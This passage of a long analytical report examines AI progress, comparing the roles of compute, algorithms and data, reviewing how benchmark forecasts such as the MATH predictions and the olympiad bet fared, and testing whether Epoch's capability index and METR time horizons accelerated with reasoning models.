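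Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the original Transformer results on translation that the architecture reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. In one comparison, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10^19. These models were much larger than those Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the estimate is independent evidence that the Transformer's gain was large by 2017.

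Their experiments are weaker evidence. They trained small language models at two sizes and found that the compute-independent improvements together saved up to a factor of 3.5 in compute. The compute-dependent improvements made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly level with the baseline. That trend fits their theory, but the compute-dependent improvements showed no benefit at either size.

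Both studies focus on algorithms, but Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest that better training text accounts for more of the gain. They combined a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues used the same text for every model, so they couldn't have seen this effect.

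Patel and Han think the main value of the new recipes was to make larger training runs possible. Such runs tend to break down because the updates become unstable or the machines run out of memory. In that case, growing compute created the problems that the new methods solved. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

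Estimates from real models are higher than those from experiments. Epoch AI lists central estimates of 3× to 20× a year, while Gundlach and colleagues get 2.1× and Patel and Han get 1.57×. Part of the difference probably comes from gains that don't appear in small experiments. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain this, but better data might.

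### How long ideas waited

If compute limits progress, a method should produce results soon after someone can afford to run it. The table lists when each idea was proposed, when a well-funded team could probably have run it, and when the result came. The middle dates are rough estimates.

| Method | Idea | Compute affordable | Result | Years from compute to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta search in chess | 1950s | About 1994 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 3 |
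| Convolutional networks for images | 1980s | 2007 to 2010 | AlexNet, 2012 | 2 to 5 |
| Learned evaluation with tree search in Go | 1990s to 2006 | About 2012 | AlphaGo, 2015 | 3 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | About 2020 | Sevenfold faster training, 2022 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning on language models | 2019 or earlier | About 2022 | o1, 2024 | 2 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2021 to 2022 | About 2020 | Large gains on word problems, 2022 | 2 |
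| Returning to saved states in Montezuma's Revenge | 2018 to 2019 | 2015 or earlier | Go-Explore, 2019 | At least 4 |

AlexNet is the standard example of an old idea succeeding once better hardware was available. Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, and researchers were already training them to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on two graphics processors, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites it as a case of the hardware lottery, because deep learning benefited from chips that manufacturers had developed for other purposes. But AlexNet also needed ImageNet's million or so labelled photographs, which became available only around 2010.

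The date when the compute becomes affordable also depends on how efficiently the method uses it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. If hardware performance doubled every two years, a team with the methods of 2019 and the training images could have matched AlexNet in about 2001. But those methods relied on nearly two decades of later research, much of it done on faster machines, so 2001 is only a lower limit on the date.

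Mixture of experts took about three decades to become useful, though it didn't solve a durable benchmark by itself. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, so they can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea to 1991 and say its benefits are largest in models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale GPT-3 reached in 2020. Developers also had to learn how to spread the sub-networks across many processors.

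Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that an important threshold for reinforcement learning on language models was a pretrained model good enough to earn rewards. The general idea was available by 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning on human preferences. By June 2022, the largest Minerva model solved a third of MATH problems in single attempts, which would have given a training run plenty of successes to reward. But o1 did not appear until more than two years later.

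In five of the seven cases, the idea existed before anyone could afford the compute to use it properly. For chain-of-thought prompting and Go-Explore, the compute was affordable before the method existed. All seven results came within about five years of the compute becoming affordable. However, the compute used for notable models grows about 17-fold in two years, so even a short gap corresponds to a large increase in compute.

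The sample is also biased because it contains only methods that worked. Nobody can list the undiscovered methods that are already affordable to run. The date when compute becomes affordable looks more useful for estimating how early a breakthrough could come than for predicting when it will.

### Very small networks on ARC-AGI-1

The clearest counterexamples come from ARC-AGI-1, where two very small models did surprisingly well without a large pretrained model. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and scored 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). It uses two networks that repeatedly update their internal state as they work on a puzzle.

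Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. As *ARC Prize 2025* describes, it starts with a draft answer and a set of notes, and then does the following up to 16 times:

1. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the draft answer and the current notes.
2. It uses the notes to improve the draft answer.

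This lets the network correct mistakes in its earlier drafts. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, above DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, is even smaller. Vahdati and colleagues report that it scores 20% to 34% with 76,000 parameters. It trains on each puzzle separately and looks for the puzzle's shortest description, on the principle that a rule that compresses the examples well is probably the right one.

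Both systems could be built without waiting for a larger language model, which is good evidence that ideas were the bottleneck for part of the benchmark, but not for the rest. The Tiny Recursive Model scored only 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and much larger systems have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that these models train from scratch on the competition's own tasks, so they learn nothing that applies outside grid puzzles.

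A recursive network with few parameters can still need a lot of compute, because it uses them many times for each answer. The results show that these methods didn't need the pretraining compute of a language model, but not how early a team could have afforded them. Part of the delay may have come from a lack of attention, since both systems appeared after the ARC prize money had grown substantially.

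### Why dates alone can't settle it

Compute for the largest models has grown nearly every year, so almost every breakthrough coincides with more compute than ever. This makes it hard to tell from historical data whether compute or new methods caused the breakthrough. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year while compute grows fourfold a year. The data fit equally well if the added compute accounts for all 10 points, or if it accounts for 2 and new methods account for the other 8.

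Researchers can try to separate the effects of compute and new methods by comparing developers that used different amounts of compute in the same year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows why this can fail. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms in a given year. But developers probably test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use, so the quality of an algorithm affects the size of the run.

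The resulting error can make the estimate too low or too high. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the estimate attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates progress in methods. If better algorithms let a developer use less data, the estimate overstates that progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when algorithm quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

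Whitfill estimated the size of the error by comparing how strongly the loss falls as data grows. Controlled experiments give an exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from historical models. They divided by this exponent to estimate yearly progress, so their result could be about nine times too high. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

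Applying a ninefold correction to the whole growth rate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold over the 11 years. That seems too small, since the Transformer alone gave at least a 20-fold gain in the translation results. Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data.

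Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the method and the compute separately, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, but few groups can afford to run similar experiments at the scale where the disputed gains appear. Forecasting models often don't account for the problem. *GATE*, for instance, multiplies compute by a single efficiency factor and acknowledges that this doesn't capture how improvements vary with scale.

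Separate teams sometimes get similar results at nearly the same time. At the 2025 olympiad, for example, Harmonic's formal system solved the same five problems as the language models from Google and OpenAI. This suggests that conditions had become favourable for several methods at once, as the compute-first view predicts. But the companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so ideas could have spread between them.

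Whitfill also suggests looking for an outside event that changes a developer's compute without changing the quality of its methods. US export controls on advanced chips come close. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek, working under those controls, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, about eleven times as many, on better chips for a Llama model that was no stronger. But the designs, data and chips all differed, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek could also learn from methods that better-equipped companies had already shown to work, so the comparison is better evidence of how little compute a developer needs to catch up than of whether it would have made the discoveries first.

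## What forecasters expected shortly before the jumps

Written forecasts are evidence of which gains looked likely beforehand, which nobody can tell from the dates of breakthroughs. Many such forecasts exist for the benchmarks in this history. A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged how fast known methods would improve or when a new method would arrive. The outcome can also depend on how the organisers settle the question, for instance on whether a system may use a calculator.

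Many of the early forecasts in the table come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt set up in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt is a Berkeley professor whose group had published MATH and MMLU. Other forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general. The institute now surveys a similar panel, LEAP, every month.

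| Forecast made | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug.–Sept. 2021 | Hypermind | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Aug.–Sept. 2021 | Hypermind | Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Aug.–Sept. 2021 | Hypermind | Best adversarial CIFAR-10 score, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Aug.–Sept. 2021 | Hypermind | Best MATH score, June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% by January 2025 |
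| 2021 | Alexander Wei | Best MATH score, July 2025 | 30% | 94.8% by January 2025 |
| 2022 | Paul Christiano | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Under 8% | Yes |
| 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Over 16% | Yes |
| June–Oct. 2022 | XPT superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes |
| June–Oct. 2022 | XPT experts | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes |
| July 2022 | Hypermind | Best MMLU score, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
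| Dec. 2024 | ARC Prize | Search in every leading AI system | In 12 to 24 months | o3-preview's ARC score came that month |
| May 2025 | Epoch AI analyst | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Over 50% | 40.7% |
| July 2025 | Manifold traders | Olympiad gold by 2025 | About 40% | Yes |
| Nov.–Dec. 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

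### MATH and MMLU

The MATH forecasts looked bold at the time. The best model scored 6.9%, and Steinhardt's group had calculated that reaching 40% would take an impractical 10^35 parameters. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) recalls being surprised that forecasters predicted more than 50% by 2025. At least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because models were so far from solving it. Wei, then his doctoral student, predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

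Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high a day earlier. The forecasters failed to anticipate a new method, since nobody had yet combined Minerva's techniques when they made their predictions.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter, which probably made some of them look overconfident. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the score in 2026. Its members gave about a 25% chance that the 2026 record would be higher than the score Minerva had already reached. A comment on Steinhardt's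 review cited the language test LAMBADA as a precedent, since the record on it rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

The contest also covered tests whose scores did not jump. Results were somewhat above the forecast of 73.0% on Something Something v2, a video test, and somewhat below the forecast on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures.

Forecasts for the following year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, which he reviewed in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. Most of the likely sources of improvement he had listed in advance occurred, though he forgot that larger models usually also train on more data. The crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was slightly better than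 his.

Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. Their error was mostly about the trend, because the gain came mainly from scaling, with GPT-4.

By January 2025, the MATH record was far above every forecast from 2021. Barnett (2021) had posted the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* on Metaculus, which resolved it at 94.8%.

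### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, had been debating whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden leaps. In November 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on, and later published their probabilities that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. The system had to exist before the contest and work under time limits similar to the contest's. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

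Christiano was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem of each contest, giving a system less than a 4% chance of solving it under the same conditions. He thought a gold medal depended partly on luck, because in some years four or five of the problems suit a machine. A former contestant who had served on the jury of another olympiad wrote that in 2015, for example, a specialised system might have scored 35 points without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth problem, in combinatorics.

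This is close to what happened in 2025, when the systems from Google and OpenAI solved every problem except the sixth, which was also in combinatorics. AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem of 2024, but it took far longer than the time limit. Christiano was wrong about gold but right to give the hardest problem a lower probability.

Prediction markets were not much more certain just before the result. Manifold's market on the question had been around 85%, but it fell during 2025 to about 40% shortly before OpenAI's announcement, then jumped to 93% afterwards. Burnham, of Epoch AI, gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly because the problems might happen to suit it. He was right to expect a gold medal and right about why the choice of problems mattered, but wrong about the method, because the winning systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

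### How much one outcome proves

On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of p has a Brier score of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. The log score is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, a measure of surprise in bits. Lower scores are better on both.

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave only an upper and a lower limit, so the table treats them as exact forecasts of 8% and 16%.

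| Forecast of gold | Brier score, gold | Brier score, no gold | Log score, gold | Log score, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (XPT superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.00 | 5.44 | 0.03 |
| 8% (Christiano) | 0.85 | 0.01 | 3.64 | 0.12 |
| 16% (Yudkowsky) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so he scored exactly one bit better, though both scored worse than a 50% forecast would have. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight, or 67% against 33%. If no system had won gold, Christiano would have scored only 0.13 bits better, which would have justified giving him about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky.

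Even this overstates how much we can infer about the two people from the outcome. Christiano noted that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to update very little. If 16% were the right probability for events of this kind, a 16% forecaster would gain on average 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits per question over an 8% forecaster. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, which takes 4.3 bits, would require nearly 90 independent questions.

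Forecasting questions about different AI benchmarks are also far from independent. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised scores on MATH, GPQA and FrontierMath at about the same time, so a forecaster who did not anticipate that method would have been wrong about all three.

### ARC Prize in December 2024

Chollet and colleagues described ARC-AGI-1 as "unbeaten" as of 5 December 2024. They expected every leading AI system to adopt program synthesis and related test-time search within 12 to 24 months, and test-time training to become popular from 2026. Later that month, OpenAI announced that o3-preview had scored up to 87.5% on the benchmark.

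Some forecasters had reasoned that if a test remained unsolved after five months of scrutiny, with a $600,000 prize on offer, that was strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist." But the competition's results reflected only what its entrants knew, and OpenAI was developing o3 privately.

Whether their forecast about methods was wrong depends on how o3 is classified. If its repeated sampling counts as test-time search, a leading system was using search almost immediately after the forecast. If o3's gain came mainly from reinforcement learning, they had emphasised a different method from the one that raised the score. Their statement about the prize remained true because o3-preview did not run under the competition's limits.

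### The AI Digest survey

In late 2024 AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, began asking readers to predict what several measures would be at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 people who took part came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. About a third of respondents gave usable 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the outcome.

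| Measure, end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
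| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

A well-calibrated group's 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes, and the average here is 77%. The median benchmark forecasts were also fairly close to the actual results, with Cybench as the main exception. Epoch read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found that some had not extrapolated the existing trend on Cybench, while others had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report a high hacking score.

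The FrontierMath forecast was close partly because two errors cancelled out. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's score in December 2024 already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before o3 was announced. According to Epoch, this earlier median was about 30 points too low, while the median after o3 was about 10 points too high. The earlier forecasters did not anticipate a new method, and the later ones extrapolated too far from a single jump.

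Epoch's analyst made the second mistake too. In May 2025, he expected scores on FrontierMath to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and in hindsight he thinks even a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. Another Epoch article from the same month warned that progress in reasoning models might soon slow. The analyst now thinks he relied too much on o3's jump and on the benchmark's difficulty levels, which don't neatly separate what AI systems can and can't solve.

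Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were:

- **Cybersecurity, from low to medium:** 60%, and it happened.
- **Autonomy, from low to medium:** 65%, and it happened.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high:** 30%, and it happened.
- **Persuasion, from medium to high:** 40%, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question had no answer.

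The average Brier score on the three settled questions is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents often assumed that revenue would double or triple. Even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains part of the error. The rest came from revenue growing faster than respondents assumed.

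People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did not forecast the five benchmarks significantly better or worse than people who expected it later.

### Experts and superforecasters

The XPT included the olympiad and three language-model benchmarks, one of which, QuALITY, tests understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the results that occurred.

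| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they also underestimated progress. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's score. Steinhardt suggests that some had not yet heard of Minerva, which appeared around the time the first forecasts were due.

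The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their low AI forecasts therefore don't reflect a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

Across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but predicting no change would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark.

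The institute's newer surveys found similar errors. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. However, a comment on the report points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and four earlier models had together solved three. The standard error of a 33% score on 15 problems is about 12 points, so this is weaker evidence of a jump than the percentages suggest.

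In April 2026 LEAP asked about a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. The horizon was then 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Those forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median can be right only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

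### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts overestimated progress, so listing only the surprises would make forecasters look more cautious than they were. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes one forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the same review rates as mostly false.

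Some forecasts also included harder tasks that AI systems were unlikely to manage. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI systems should complete about five of the ten by December. By 13 August the author counted three of the easier ones as done or probably done:

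- playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old;
- making a simple visual novel game;
- solving the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad, where several systems achieved perfect scores.

It was unclear whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, and no system had made a coherent four-minute film from a short prompt. Of the harder tasks, only a publishable mathematics paper was arguably within reach. Agents had proved new results, but several people doubted that agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Nobody had found an AI that had planned a whole wedding, and no system had matched a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2.

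The author concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, most clearly in mathematics. This is a personal judgement, made with some help from two AI models, and the author warns that easily specified tasks are also easier for AI.

### When the rules decide the answer

For some forecasts, the rules about which results count matter as much as the results. Steinhardt's 2023 figure of 69.6% on MATH excluded a method that added about 10 points, because its developers had trained it on data the rules did not allow. A few weeks after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that runs code, and some forecasters asked why this should not count. The rules banned calculators. One commenter explained that on many competition problems, a program can test a thousand possible answers, which removes most of the mathematical difficulty. The human scores also came from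 people without calculators.

FrontierMath had a similar problem in the AI Digest survey. The starting score of 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch's tests determined the final result. Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so the forecasters started from a number that was too high by Epoch's measure. They predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but scores stayed near 80%. Epoch estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors and doubted that these explained the shortfall. OpenAI's later audit found that about a sixth of the problems had faulty tests, which may explain part of the miss.

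ForecastBench tests AI forecasting and adds new questions every two weeks. It has no fixed maximum score, but its human reference score can go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver guessed 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed 1 to 2 years. Scores then rose without a clear jump. In 2026 the institute announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which would support Cowen's guess.

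Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, disputes this claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute compares new models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for the different questions but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

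## Whether method changes alter the overall trend, and how forecasts can allow for them

A single benchmark is a poor guide to whether a new method changed the overall pace of AI progress, because it covers one kind of task and eventually saturates. Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon partly avoid these problems by combining many tasks of different difficulty. Both began rising faster in 2024.

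### How the two measures work

The ECI places about 200 models on one scale. Epoch can't simply average their benchmark scores, because most models have taken only a minority of the tests. As Lewis explains, it assumes that every score follows the same formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model scores 88% on a benchmark 2 units below its capability and 27% on one that is 1 unit above it. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

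METR bases its time horizon on how long skilled people take to complete tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's formula resembles Epoch's, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. Applied to these two figures, it implies that the model would complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks, so the horizon isn't a hard limit.

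Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The April 2026 report that found acceleration on three of four measures, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested eight possible shapes for the trend. The slowest is a single straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Between them are a line that may bend once, four curves that steepen gradually, and a pair of separate lines for models with and without reasoning training. To compare the curves, Epoch did the following:

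1. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, at least four or five.
2. It used the curve to predict later scores and measured the error, mainly over the next six months.
3. It added the next model to the data and repeated the process.

This is a better test than checking how well a curve fits the whole history, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models had a one-off rise in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. Several of the gradually steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch already knew that reasoning models mattered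 when it chose the curves. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems. A single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Epoch therefore warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks without easy checks.

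In an update with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 ECI points a year and other models gain 6. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the trend line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at about 132.6. The initial rise was therefore 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

In its studies of technological history, AI Impacts also measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, and generally looks for jumps of at least ten years. By that standard, the arrival of reasoning models was a small jump. The faster pace afterwards mattered more, adding as much as the initial rise within about seven months. By GPT-5's release in August 2025, the trend line for reasoning models was nearly 12 points above the older one.

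### Did the change come before reasoning models?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released. It dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024, one month after that release. If the ECI sped up in April, something other than reasoning models must have started the change.

The fitting method could have produced the April date. Epoch's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. If the actual change was a jump in September, a trend line that can bend but not jump will therefore tend to place the change months too early.

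However, models without reasoning training also seem to have been speeding up. The top score rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year, models without reasoning training gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. That is much faster than the 6 points a year Epoch fitted to the whole period, and not far below the pace of reasoning models. Part of this gain came from GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run.

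Reasoning models probably explain the rise in September 2024 and much of the pace since then, but the data don't show how fast scores would have grown without them. Epoch notes that several changes arrived within a few months, including more test-time compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

### Measures without a natural unit

Lewis objects that neither measure has a natural unit of capability. The ECI doesn't establish that a rise from 130 to 140 is the same improvement as one from 150 to 160, because the size of each step comes from Epoch's formula, and other formulas fit the data about equally well. Lewis concedes that changing the formula mostly affects small differences, but judging whether progress accelerated requires comparing the sizes of steps.

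The time horizon is measured in a real unit, minutes, but it gives strange results if capability is assumed to be proportional to it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes in the data Lewis used, and Opus 4.6 had 719, so that one upgrade would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same upgrade is a little more than one doubling. Lewis finds that each doubling corresponds to completing about 6 more percentage points of METR's tasks, so steady gains in the share of tasks completed appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

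Lewis suggests that a shift towards multi-step tasks produced the 2024 acceleration, which would also explain why WeirdML shows no acceleration. METR joined a set of short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short set. WeirdML is a single test that probably separates models less sharply than the longer tasks do. Epoch's explanation, that developers didn't train for WeirdML, also fits, so the WeirdML result can't distinguish the two.

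Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting the index value itself, but they still have to decide what that value would mean in practice and allow for revisions. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 154.0 to 153.1 between two editions of Epoch's data.

### A forecast made in June 2024

The ECI did not exist in June 2024, but its later scores can be used to reconstruct a forecast from that date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that month, scores 130. Epoch AI puts the pace before April 2024 at about 8 points a year. Extending that pace for nearly 14 months gives 139 for August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, scored 150. At 8 points a year, the index would not have reached 150 until December 2026, about 16 months later.

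A forecaster could also use the average pace over a period that already contains jumps, but this works only if jumps are as frequent in that period as they will be in the future. The record rose from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The average pace up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10.3 points a year measured from Gopher but only 5.0 measured from GPT-3.5, so moving the starting point by three months changes the forecast from 142 to 136. Epoch also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and its interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110.

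A third approach is to keep the plain trend and add an explicit yearly chance of a method change. The calculation below uses these assumptions:

- A method change adds 4.7 points at once and raises the pace from 8 to 14 points a year.
- At most one change happens before August 2025, and it is equally likely to begin at any time.
- Scores scatter around the forecast by about five points either way in 90% of cases, which is roughly the width of Epoch's interval for the older models.

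Perhaps one comparable change in language models, chain-of-thought prompting, occurred in the four years between GPT-3 and June 2024. That suggests about a 25% chance of such a change each year, but a single event is weak evidence, so the table also includes 10% and 50%.

| Forecast made in June 2024 | Average forecast for August 2025 | Chance of 150 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 139 | Less than 0.1% |
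| Average pace since GPT-3.5 | 136 | Less than 0.1% |
| Average pace since Gopher | 142 | 0.3% |
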